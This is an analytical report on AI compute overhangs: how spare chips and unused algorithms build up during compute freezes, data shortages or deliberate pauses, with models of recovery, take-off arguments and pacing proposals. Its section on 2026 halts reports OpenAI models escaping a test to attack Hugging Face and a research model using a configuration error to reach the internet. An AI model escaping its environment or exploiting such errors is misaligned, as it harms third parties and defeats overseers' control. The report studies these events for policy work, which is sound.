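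However productive AI researchers turn out to be, most of what they find will be useful at the scale they work at, and labs will use it immediately. Their work would do more to sustain progress during the compute freeze than to add to the overhang of unused algorithms.

### Chinese laboratories under chip controls

Chinese AI companies have faced something like a partial freeze since 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of its most advanced AI chips. Their compute has kept growing, but they have had much less than their American competitors.

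DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in late 2024, is the best-known example of what they achieved. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on the better H100s and performed no better. DeepSeek-V3 used several methods that save compute, including mixture of experts and lower-precision arithmetic. But the 11-fold difference doesn't measure the effect of DeepSeek's algorithms alone, since the chips and the designs differed in many ways, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

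This fits the distinction between methods that labs can use now and methods that have to wait for more compute. DeepSeek built its savings into its next model instead of waiting until it could get more chips. Mixture of experts is also one of the methods that help more at larger scale, so a lab under chip controls evidently had enough compute to benefit from at least one of them.

By late 2026, the US had about nine times China's compute but led in research by only a few months, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). A leading American lab had about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. At the worked example's rates, a lab with 3.5 times less compute and equally good algorithms would be six months behind. The actual gap of a few months is therefore about what the difference in chips would produce by itself, or perhaps a little smaller.

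Chinese labs have also been able to learn from American labs, which have more chips and can discover which methods work at large scale. Parrack warns that China could close much of the gap with the US by copying methods, stealing models or training its own models on the output of American ones. If compute stopped growing everywhere, no lab would be far enough ahead for others to learn from.

DeepSeek-V3 doesn't show whether more chips would bring Chinese labs a jump, because DeepSeek trained it under export controls. Testing that would require a lab that suddenly received several years' worth of chips while its methods stayed the same. Parrack's figures suggest a modest effect. A 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, since research is hard to divide among more experiments and workers. A Chinese lab that caught up in chips would therefore do research at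 American speed, which would stop the gap from growing but not close it. It could also train a model 3.5 times as large, equivalent to another six months of progress at the old rate.

If export controls were lifted, a lab they had restricted could rent chips within weeks, because the chips already exist. Progress could therefore be more abrupt than after a worldwide freeze, even though the controls hold back less of it. Ending a ban on large training runs could have the same effect on a larger scale if factories had kept making chips during the ban.

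### When the chips return

When a worldwide freeze ends, there is no such stock of chips to buy. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements depend on years of manufacturing and construction. If the freeze began with the loss of chip factories, companies would have to rebuild them before data centers could grow, and a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years to build. A shortage of electricity could end faster. Some chips might be waiting in warehouses for a connection, as they were in 2025, and a large new power plant could power a whole site at once. But few companies would spend three years buying chips they could not plug in, since those chips would lose value every year.

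Suppose, generously, that compute returns to its old growth of 3.5-fold a year on the day the freeze ends. With β = 1, progress is at first *slower* than before the stall:

| | Growth in compute | Growth in algorithms | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 12.25-fold |
| First year after the freeze | 3.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Second year | 3.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 7.7-fold |
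| Third year | 3.5-fold | 2.9-fold | 10.2-fold |

In this model, the frontier is about 28 months behind the old trend when the freeze ends and almost 36 months behind three years later. The gap widens because researchers have spent the three-year freeze using up the ideas they could find with the old stock of chips. The remaining ideas are harder, and experimental compute has only begun to grow again. Progress made during the freeze therefore comes at the expense of progress in the years after it.

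Methods discovered during the freeze whose benefits grow with scale would offset some of this. One discovery like the Transformer would raise first-year growth in effective compute from 5.3-fold to about 7.6-fold, and one that depended on scale as strongly as the 2022 correction would raise it to nearly tenfold. Progress would slightly exceed the old rate only with both. New discoveries that can be made only at larger scales might add more, and so might AI systems doing research, which could use each new chip far better than people did before the freeze.

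But labs can't realize any of these gains until they have the new chips. A lab that believes its method would give a hundredfold gain at a hundred times the scale still needs the data centers to train with it, and it will get them one site at a time.

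## Does spare compute build up when data or new methods run short?

A data shortage or a missing method can leave labs with plenty of chips but short of ideas. A single good idea could end either stall, and ideas spread much faster than companies can build chip factories. The speed of recovery would then depend on how many chips labs had accumulated and how easily they could move chips from other work.

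### Why larger runs need more text

Developers count text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND operations. A lab can therefore spend the same compute on a large model and a little text or on a small model and a lot of text. According to Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, earlier experiments found that the two should grow in proportion. If r is the best number of tokens per parameter, then

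D = √(rC / 6)

and the need for text grows with the square root of compute. When compute grows 3.5-fold a year, as in the worked example, a lab needs 1.9 times as much text each year. The supply of web text grows by only about 3 percent a year, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

Nesov, the source of the worked example's figures for compute growth, expects the need for data to rise even faster, because r, the number of training tokens per parameter, has been rising too. It was about 20 in the 2022 research that corrected the balance between model size and data, and Meta measured 40 for Llama 3. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, need three to six times as many tokens per active parameter, which brings r to between 120 and 240.

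The datasets that labs have disclosed are much smaller than these ratios require. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta used 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has about 240 trillion tokens from before 2023, including low-quality text. The table assumes that a lab could assemble 100 trillion usable tokens.

| Size of run (operations) | Tokens per active parameter | Text needed (trillions of tokens) | Passes over 100 trillion tokens |
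|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> (possible in 2026) | 120 | 280 | 3 |
| 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> (possible in 2026) | 240 | 400 | 4 |
| 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> (2028 or 2029) | 240 | 1,400 | 14 |
| 1.7 × 10<sup>29</sup> (43 times the 2026 run) | 240 | 2,600 | 26 |

Nesov made the first three estimates of the text needed, and the last applies the same formula to three more years of growth. Nesov expects natural text to run out by about 2029. Such dates are somewhat doubtful, since Muennighoff and colleagues cite a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, and labs kept scaling up after that. Some kinds of text are scarcer than the totals suggest. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics, medical text and languages other than English among them.

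### How far repetition stretches the supply

Labs can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what this costs. One model went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an equally large model that saw 178 billion tokens once. The researchers summarized their results in a formula:

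D′ = U × [1 + H × (1 − e<sup>−R/H</sup>)]

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, H is a constant of about 15, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. Four passes over the unique text are as useful as 3.7 times as much fresh text, 14 passes are as useful as 9.7 times as much, and 26 passes are as useful as 13 times as much. This multiple never exceeds 16, however often a lab repeats its text. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in computer code could double the usable supply, even for models tested only on ordinary language.

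Newer results for heavy repetition are less encouraging. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, find that a second pass is almost as good as fresh text, but that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)<sup>0.24</sup> passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 240. In about a quarter of the runs they could check, repetition left the model worse than a single pass would have, which is impossible under the 2023 formula.

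Chai and Xiong's fitted curves also show how much compute a lab can usefully apply to a fixed supply of text. With half a billion unique tokens, the best model has 164 million parameters and makes 5.3 passes through the text. This takes 43 times as much compute as training a model of the ideal size for a single pass. With enough fresh text, a lab could do as well with 26 times the single-pass compute. If the text is fixed, going beyond 43 times makes the model worse.

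Compute also happens to grow 43-fold in the three-year case. If the same ratio held for the largest models, labs could use three years of new chips to train on repeated data and still gain from it, though less each year. A data shortage would then slow progress gradually before stalling it. But the models behind these curves had at most 361 million parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Labs may also already repeat their best text, which would leave less room for further repetition.

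Better training recipes can get more out of the same text. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited compute. They found that large models needed up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which keeps parameters small and so makes memorization harder. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). With five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, they matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that ever more and larger models would raise this to at most about five times as much text.

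Because the need for text grows only with the square root of compute, a fivefold saving would cover about 27-fold growth in compute. In the worked example, that would postpone the shortage by more than two and a half years. The models that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch used at most 1.6 billion tokens of unique text, so applying the result to trillions of tokens is a long extrapolation.

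Some of these recipes are limited more by time than by chips. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, increased the useful number of passes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 8 to 32, partly by using smaller batches. A batch is the text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Extra chips can process a large batch faster, but the adjustments have to happen one after another, and smaller batches require more of them. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years to get near its best result.

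A lab that relied on this recipe could have a vast surplus of chips and still have to wait. Ensembles avoid this wait because a lab can train all the models in parallel. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) treats them as a separate way to use extra compute to improve performance without overfitting.

### Chips with other jobs

Labs that run short of text would probably still use their new chips. Many of the chips would serve customers, and reinforcement learning can use a great deal of compute because the model produces its own attempts at each problem. Labs can also use chips to generate training text. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. The new model performed better than the first.

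The overhang remains despite these uses, because a lab can reassign chips it already has. If a new idea made large training runs worthwhile again, the lab could move many of its chips to training within weeks, though this would slow its service, reduce its revenue and postpone experiments. After a compute freeze, by contrast, labs might have to wait years for new factories. Chips at different sites would still be hard to combine, but this would be less of a problem for a lab that builds large sites for its own research.

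The bigger doubt is whether anyone would keep buying chips at the old rate. In the worked example, spending has to grow 2.5-fold a year, and investors might not pay for that if models stopped improving. One guess in the discussion of Nesov's work is that AI not much better than that of 2025 would earn a winning company about $100 billion a year. That could pay for very large data centers, but not for spending that grows 16-fold in three years. The stock that builds up during a data shortage therefore depends heavily on customers:

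| Chip purchases during the stall | Growth in compute over three years | Months of old progress |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stays on its old trend of 3.5-fold a year | 43-fold | 18 |
| Compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the latest rate for the world's stock | 18-fold | 14 |
| Buyers spend the same sum every year | 5-fold | 8 |

Progress would be most abrupt if a lab solved its data problem overnight and had 43 times its earlier training compute. That increase would bring 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the lab enlarged its runs by up to tenfold at a time, the first larger run would bring 11 of those months and the second would bring the rest. A bolder lab could go straight to the largest run and get all 18 at once.

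Methods that save compute could make the jump even larger. During a data shortage, they reduce the compute needed for training but barely improve the best models, so their benefit accumulates. If researchers kept finding them at the old rate, effective compute would rise the full 1,840-fold when the shortage ended, and the frontier would return to its old trend. But researchers with too many chips and too little text have more reason to look for methods that need less text, which labs would use immediately.

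The idea that ends the shortage may also take time to apply. If it were a way to generate good training text, a lab would have to generate up to 2,500 trillion tokens before training on them, which would occupy many of the same chips.

### Reinforcement learning after 2024

The closest real case began in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Labs soon applied the method widely to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Before o1, larger pretraining runs seemed to be improving models less than developers had hoped, though there was no general stall. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-4.5 scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten and that OpenAI then quietly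 retired it.

The new method, reinforcement learning, could run on existing clusters, and its share of their compute grew very quickly. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining for o1 and about 10 percent for its successor, o3. In July 2025 xAI presented a chart implying that the two used equal compute for Grok 4. Relative to pretraining, this is a hundredfold increase in under a year, though it spans two companies. Compute in the worked example takes more than three and a half years to grow that much. The increase was affordable because reinforcement learning started so small that a hundredfold increase only doubled the total cost of training.

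Reinforcement learning improved models little for the compute it used. On a mathematics benchmark that Ord examined, letting a model reason 100 times as long typically raised its score from about 20 percent to 80 percent. It took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to produce the same improvement. Ord combines this with other estimates to conclude that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next.

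By that conversion, the hundredfold increase between o1 and Grok 4 was equivalent to about 4.6-fold growth in pretraining compute, or seven months of progress at the worked example's old rate. The longer reasoning that the method made possible added more. In one of Ord's examples, a model could make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long, which is equivalent to roughly tenfold growth in training compute, or 11 months of progress. That gain came with a single change of model, but it also made each answer about 30 times as expensive. These conversions combine several rough estimates, but they suggest a jump equal to less than a year of progress, followed by a period of faster progress.

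Ord thinks the gain from scaling up reinforcement learning while it used little compute could happen only once. By October 2025, reinforcement learning compute had grown about a millionfold from its start, while total training compute had at most doubled. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one by almost ten. Ord calculates that another millionfold increase for a model like Grok 4 would take five years' worth of the world's electricity production.

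Nesov was also cautious in 2025, for a different reason. Researchers had compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at the same problem. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the originals overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. If so, reinforcement learning could not go far beyond what pretraining had already put into the model. Nesov left open that much more compute might create new abilities, as it had for the game-playing program AlphaZero.

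*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours and fitted S-shaped curves to the results. These curves flatten out, as one would expect if a given training recipe yields a limited gain. But labs can change the recipe and add new kinds of problems. A commenter on Ord's essay points out that reinforcement learning teaches models some skills they cannot learn from natural text, so labs might reasonably give it most of their compute even if it is less efficient at improving other skills.

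Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. Claude Fable 5.2's later record score, in November 2026, also counts against the most pessimistic reading of Ord, because it was above the recent trend more than a year after Ord predicted the end of cheap gains. Either reinforcement learning kept producing gains for longer than Ord expected, or labs found other improvements in time.

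The case is good evidence that labs can move existing chips to a new method within months. It is weaker evidence about how large a jump would follow a real stall, because the other inputs had kept improving and no large surplus of compute had built up. It also shows that a successful method can start with a tiny share of the available compute and take several rounds of scaling to use the rest.

### One last insight

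Reinforcement learning improved models that already worked well. Bostrom considered a more extreme possibility, in which AI is missing just one essential insight. *Superintelligence 6* summarizes the argument that AI could become very easy to improve if researchers found the last key insight when much else was ready.

A machine could read faster and remember more than any person but be unable to plan. Its general ability would stay below human level, however many chips its owners bought. If someone worked out how to make it plan, it would go past human level, because its speed and memory would already be superhuman. A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group concludes that a machine which reaches human level purely through better thinking would be superintelligent immediately.

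In *Superintelligence 6*, another participant replies that late key insights seem to be rare on a large scale and that one could tell the same story about any project. The stall in optical fibre shows that such insights do occur, but the recovery only returned the technology to its old trend. A third participant suggests that the right algorithm might not work at all until it was complete. This would produce a jump, but the participant admits that the suggestion needs an explanation of why AI should be like that.

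### Byrnes's case for a sudden take-off

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain, offers such an explanation in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes expects language models never to reach superintelligence (AI that is much better and faster than people at working out essentially anything) because he thinks they lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human brain has. The brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people have used it, unmodified, to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which helped their ancestors survive on the savannah. On this view, there is a powerful learning algorithm that nobody yet knows how to write down.

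Byrnes guesses that someone will find the new method in 5 to 25 years. He thinks a single gaming chip might be enough to train a system of human ability, and that the training would take at least 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4's. When the method still looks irrelevant, superintelligence might be no more than 30 person-years of work and zero to two calendar years away. In the fastest version, a single training run makes that whole transition within a week.

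Language models became useful early by imitating human writing, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games from scratch. Language models would outperform it until it was nearly finished, and few people would pay attention before then. Byrnes sees no obstacle large enough to slow its development once it can do valuable work that language models cannot. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for tricks in about 100,000 papers on the brain, which Byrnes calls a "neuroscience overhang".

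If Byrnes is right about hardware, the overhang already exists. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a system that needed a thousandth as much would take 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. A data center that can perform 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in one long run could train 200,000 such systems in the same time. Another three years of chip production would raise that to 8.6 million, but a longer stall would barely change the jump, which in this scenario depends on how little compute the new method needs.

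### Why a new method might climb in steps

In the fullest reply to Byrnes, a commenter named Ryan expects the first version of any new method to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. So somebody would get it working on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Researchers might also combine early versions with language models, which would make the change more gradual. Ryan notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet the models took many years of work to reach their current level.

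Evolution provides some support for this view. Another commenter argues that evolution could find the brain's design only by small steps, so each part must have been useful by itself. If there were 20 such parts, AI would improve a little each time researchers discovered one. The objection is that people do not have to rediscover the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Both arguments seem sound, but we can't infer from either how many parts are missing.

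The game of Go gives a rough idea of how much a new method might gain from spare compute. Ryan reads the results for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, as showing a gain of two to four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the world champion would take 30 to 300 times as much compute, so a 43-fold stock might be enough. But Ryan expects AI systems that match top humans to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The same stock would then add about two standard deviations, which is a large improvement but not enough to close a gap that wide.

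Ryan nonetheless agrees that chips could make the transition fast. As long as the new method is inefficient, its progress depends on how quickly labs can give it more compute. Labs could do that more easily if the data centers built for language models were still standing. Here, Ryan and Byrnes disagree about whether the last stage takes years or months.

Byrnes also considers why nobody has found the method already. Byrnes concedes that potentially very profitable technologies rarely make huge leaps that could have come many years earlier, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as possible exceptions. Another example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The proof supports Byrnes's claim that an answer can go undiscovered for a long time, but it counts against the further prediction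 that language models will remain ordinary research tools. If they can help find the missing method, they will probably shorten the stall.

Cheap chips would also make the search faster. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimates that training a model with as many operations as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. More people could then afford to test unusual ideas, so somebody would be more likely to find a crude version before the surplus of chips became enormous. Researchers already try many alternatives to the Transformer. Another commenter lists several that match it and none that are much better, which suggests that researchers test the obvious candidates early.

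The two stalls could therefore end at different speeds, even with the same 43-fold stock of chips. After a data shortage, labs would already know how to train very large models, so they might use the whole stock in one or two runs. A new method that first worked at a thousandth of the old frontier's scale would have to grow 43,000-fold to use it. If each run were ten times larger than the last and took three months, that would take five runs, or 15 months. At the pace at which reinforcement learning grew between o1 and Grok 4, it would take nearly two years. The old methods might still produce the best models for much of that time. When the new method overtook them, the data centers for several more increases in scale would already be built.

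## What does a deliberate pause leave behind when it is lifted?

When a data shortage or a missing method stalls AI, spare chips build up by accident. Governments and companies that deliberately pause AI can choose what to stop, so they have some control over what builds up during the pause.

### What different pauses store

The simplest kind of pause caps the compute in any single training run. Suppose governments hold the cap at the size of today's largest runs for three years, while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. Labs can use the better algorithms in runs within the cap, so the frontier keeps moving at about half its old pace. After three years it is 18 months behind the old trend, and labs have 43 times as much compute as the cap lets them put into one run. If the cap were then lifted, using all of that compute in one run would close the gap.

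A cap on capability would also leave behind unused algorithms. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until people can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies would still have an incentive to look for better algorithms, which would accumulate unused. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, capability could quickly return close to its old trend. In the three-year case, a strict cap would leave the full 1,840-fold gain in effective compute available when it was lifted. Pachocki's proposal would leave less, because labs could keep improving their models after pretraining.

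A ban on frontier research would stop new algorithms but leave chip factories running. Governments could also make companies move compute from capability research to customers and safety work. If capability research started with 66 percent of a company's compute and had to stay at that amount for three years while the total grew 43-fold, its share would fall to 1.5 percent. Algorithms would improve slowly, by about 4.8-fold on the middle estimate, as they would in a compute freeze. A limit on chips would have the same effect on algorithms, but no stock of chips would build up.

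| What the pause limits | Chips | Algorithms | Months behind the old trend after three years | Ready to use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Keep growing | Keep improving, in use | 18 | 43-fold compute (18 months of old progress) |
| Capability | Keep growing | Keep improving, unused | 36 | 1,840-fold effective compute (36 months) |
| Frontier training and research | Keep growing | Stop | 36 | 43-fold compute (18 months) |
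| Compute for capability research | Keep growing | Improve slowly, in use | 28 | 43-fold compute (18 months) |
| Total stock of chips | Stop | Improve slowly, in use | 28 | Very little until factories deliver new chips |

For three years, the best models would improve as slowly under a limit on compute for capability research as under a limit on chips. After a limit on chips was lifted, the frontier would fall even further behind the old trend, as it would after a compute freeze. But after a limit on research compute was lifted, labs could switch 43 times as much compute to training and experiments within weeks. In the model of research that gives the 4.8-fold figure, algorithms would then improve about 23-fold in a year instead of 3.5-fold, and the frontier would end that year less than two months behind the old trend. This is optimistic, since it assumes that research speed rises in proportion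 to compute and that labs can use every chip at once. Even if research speed rose only with the square root of compute, the frontier would end that year within about four months of the trend.

### How much the hardware would improve

The 43-fold figure depends on buyers spending more every year. In an online debate about pauses, one commenter argued that better hardware alone could produce an even larger increase, and that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after three years. In the worked example, price-performance rises only 2.7-fold.

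The commenter started from Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip supposedly four times as good at running AI models as the RTX 3090, and assumed three more such steps in three years (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). But Nvidia has released a new generation of these chips about every two years, so even fourfold steps would give only an eightfold gain in that time. Measured price-performance has risen more slowly, by 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year, and the lower rate gives a 2.7-fold gain over three years. At the old rate of progress, a 64-fold gain equals about 20 months of progress and a 2.7-fold gain equals about five months.

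The commenter then multiplied by another 64 for better algorithms and by eight for bigger budgets, for a total of about 32,000. The total in the worked example is 1,840, and nearly all of the difference comes from the hardware estimate. A large stock of compute therefore depends on whether companies keep buying chips during a pause. They have the most reason to do so if they can still sell customers access to the chips.

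### The proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, responded with four options:

- a temporary pause, during which companies might have to spend all their compute on serving customers
- minimum shares of compute for customers (perhaps 70 percent) and for safety research whose code and results companies would have to publish (perhaps 25 percent)
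- a rule that companies may do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors judging each company

They see the temporary pause as a stopgap and the risk ceiling as the best long-term option, though the hardest to manage well.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), another proposal from the AI Futures Project, describes a way to check such limits. A company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. In their example, capability research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent.

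If total compute grows 3.5-fold a year, a 3.3-fold cut returns capability research to the compute it had about 11 months earlier. Its compute then grows as fast as before, so the delay approaches a year and then stops growing. The minimum shares of 70 and 25 percent would leave at most 5 percent of compute for capability research, setting it back by about two years of compute growth.

Neither proposal limits how many chips a company can buy. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company could more than triple its compute for capability research as soon as the rule ended. The published totals would at least show outsiders the size of this stock, because they would include idle chips, such as new racks not yet in use. Under the nine-month rule, the stock would be finished models instead of chips. If the rule ended, a company could start using nine months' worth of better models for research the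 same day.

#### Plan A

Plan A, proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

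Plan A holds software back and relies on more compute for much of the progress before 2035. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the stock of compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an AI-driven explosion in software progress about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, such an explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the plan. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could be over in a day.

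The exact multiple is uncertain. If research speed rose with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, the multiple would be 100 in 2040 and the process would take almost four days. Most of the increase would come before the pause. At Forethought's yearly rates, compute would grow about a thousandfold from 2030 to 2035 and only about tenfold from 2035 to 2040. Unused algorithms would add to the stock, because companies could publish methods that the countries in the deal then judged too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could apply these methods almost at once.

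To prevent this, each side would be able to destroy the other's chips. *AI 2040* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this arrangement would cover the compute added since the deal. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Chips would need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep working.

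Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centers, but it would expect to lose its own in return. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild. Hesitating for a few days might be too long if the explosion took only a day. The objection seems strong for 2040, when the stock would be largest, and weaker for the first year or two of the deal.

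Forethought leans towards first banning new chips and chip factories while letting capability rise slowly through software. This would leave less unused capacity if the deal broke down. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that progress through bigger models is probably safer because their reasoning is easier to read. Forethought's main reason is that governments could allow more chips later if software progress proved too risky, but would find it very hard to destroy very expensive chips that already existed.

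#### A limit on both compute and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence until it is safe, has drafted a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. A coalition led by the United States and China would also restrict research that could lead towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

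The larger limit, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, is about 4,000 times smaller than the biggest training run that a data center planned for 2026 could support. Existing models would stay in use, so the frontier would stay where it was when the agreement began. But if algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, and the gains worked at small scale, a run at the limit would match the 2026 data center's biggest run in less than seven years. A limit on compute alone could not last for decades, which is why the draft also covers research.

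The agreement would leave chips in the world's data centers. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones as factories made them, and check that owners used them only for permitted work. The number of chips could therefore keep growing, though probably more slowly, since companies would have no better models to sell. If the research limits worked, there would be few new algorithms to run on those chips. But labs could still return to large training runs at once if the agreement collapsed, because the supervised chips would remain usable.

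### Short halts in 2026

Two leading companies have tried much smaller pauses. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed its scaling because safety standards had to stay ahead of the risks (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). In July, its models had escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs continued (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*).

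OpenAI halted training in September for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws the agents found. Training resumed on October 1.

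*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no safety or security incident had led to the delay. He calls the delay very substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

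These halts are far too short to count as stalls. At the worked example's rates, effective compute grows by about a third in six weeks, so very little could build up. But they show how much of the lost time a company can recover if it stops only one activity. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continued. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the delay, but even if the result were several times larger, Anthropic would still regain most of the six weeks.

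A waiting period before companies use new models for research would do more. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to 14. Lifland estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the same group and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to every new model, but it is still modest because researchers can keep using a model that is only slightly worse.

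### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

If two countries pause together, the chips they accumulate let a follower that cheats catch up faster. In Gan's example, where compute doubles every six months, the time the follower needs falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.74 after two. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

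Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to cooperate. In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other responds too late. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month. If the other country has *w* months in which to respond, the chance of a discovery in time is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. A cheat who is found out in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating therefore does not pay if

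m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter the follower lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

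| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart after a discovery | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
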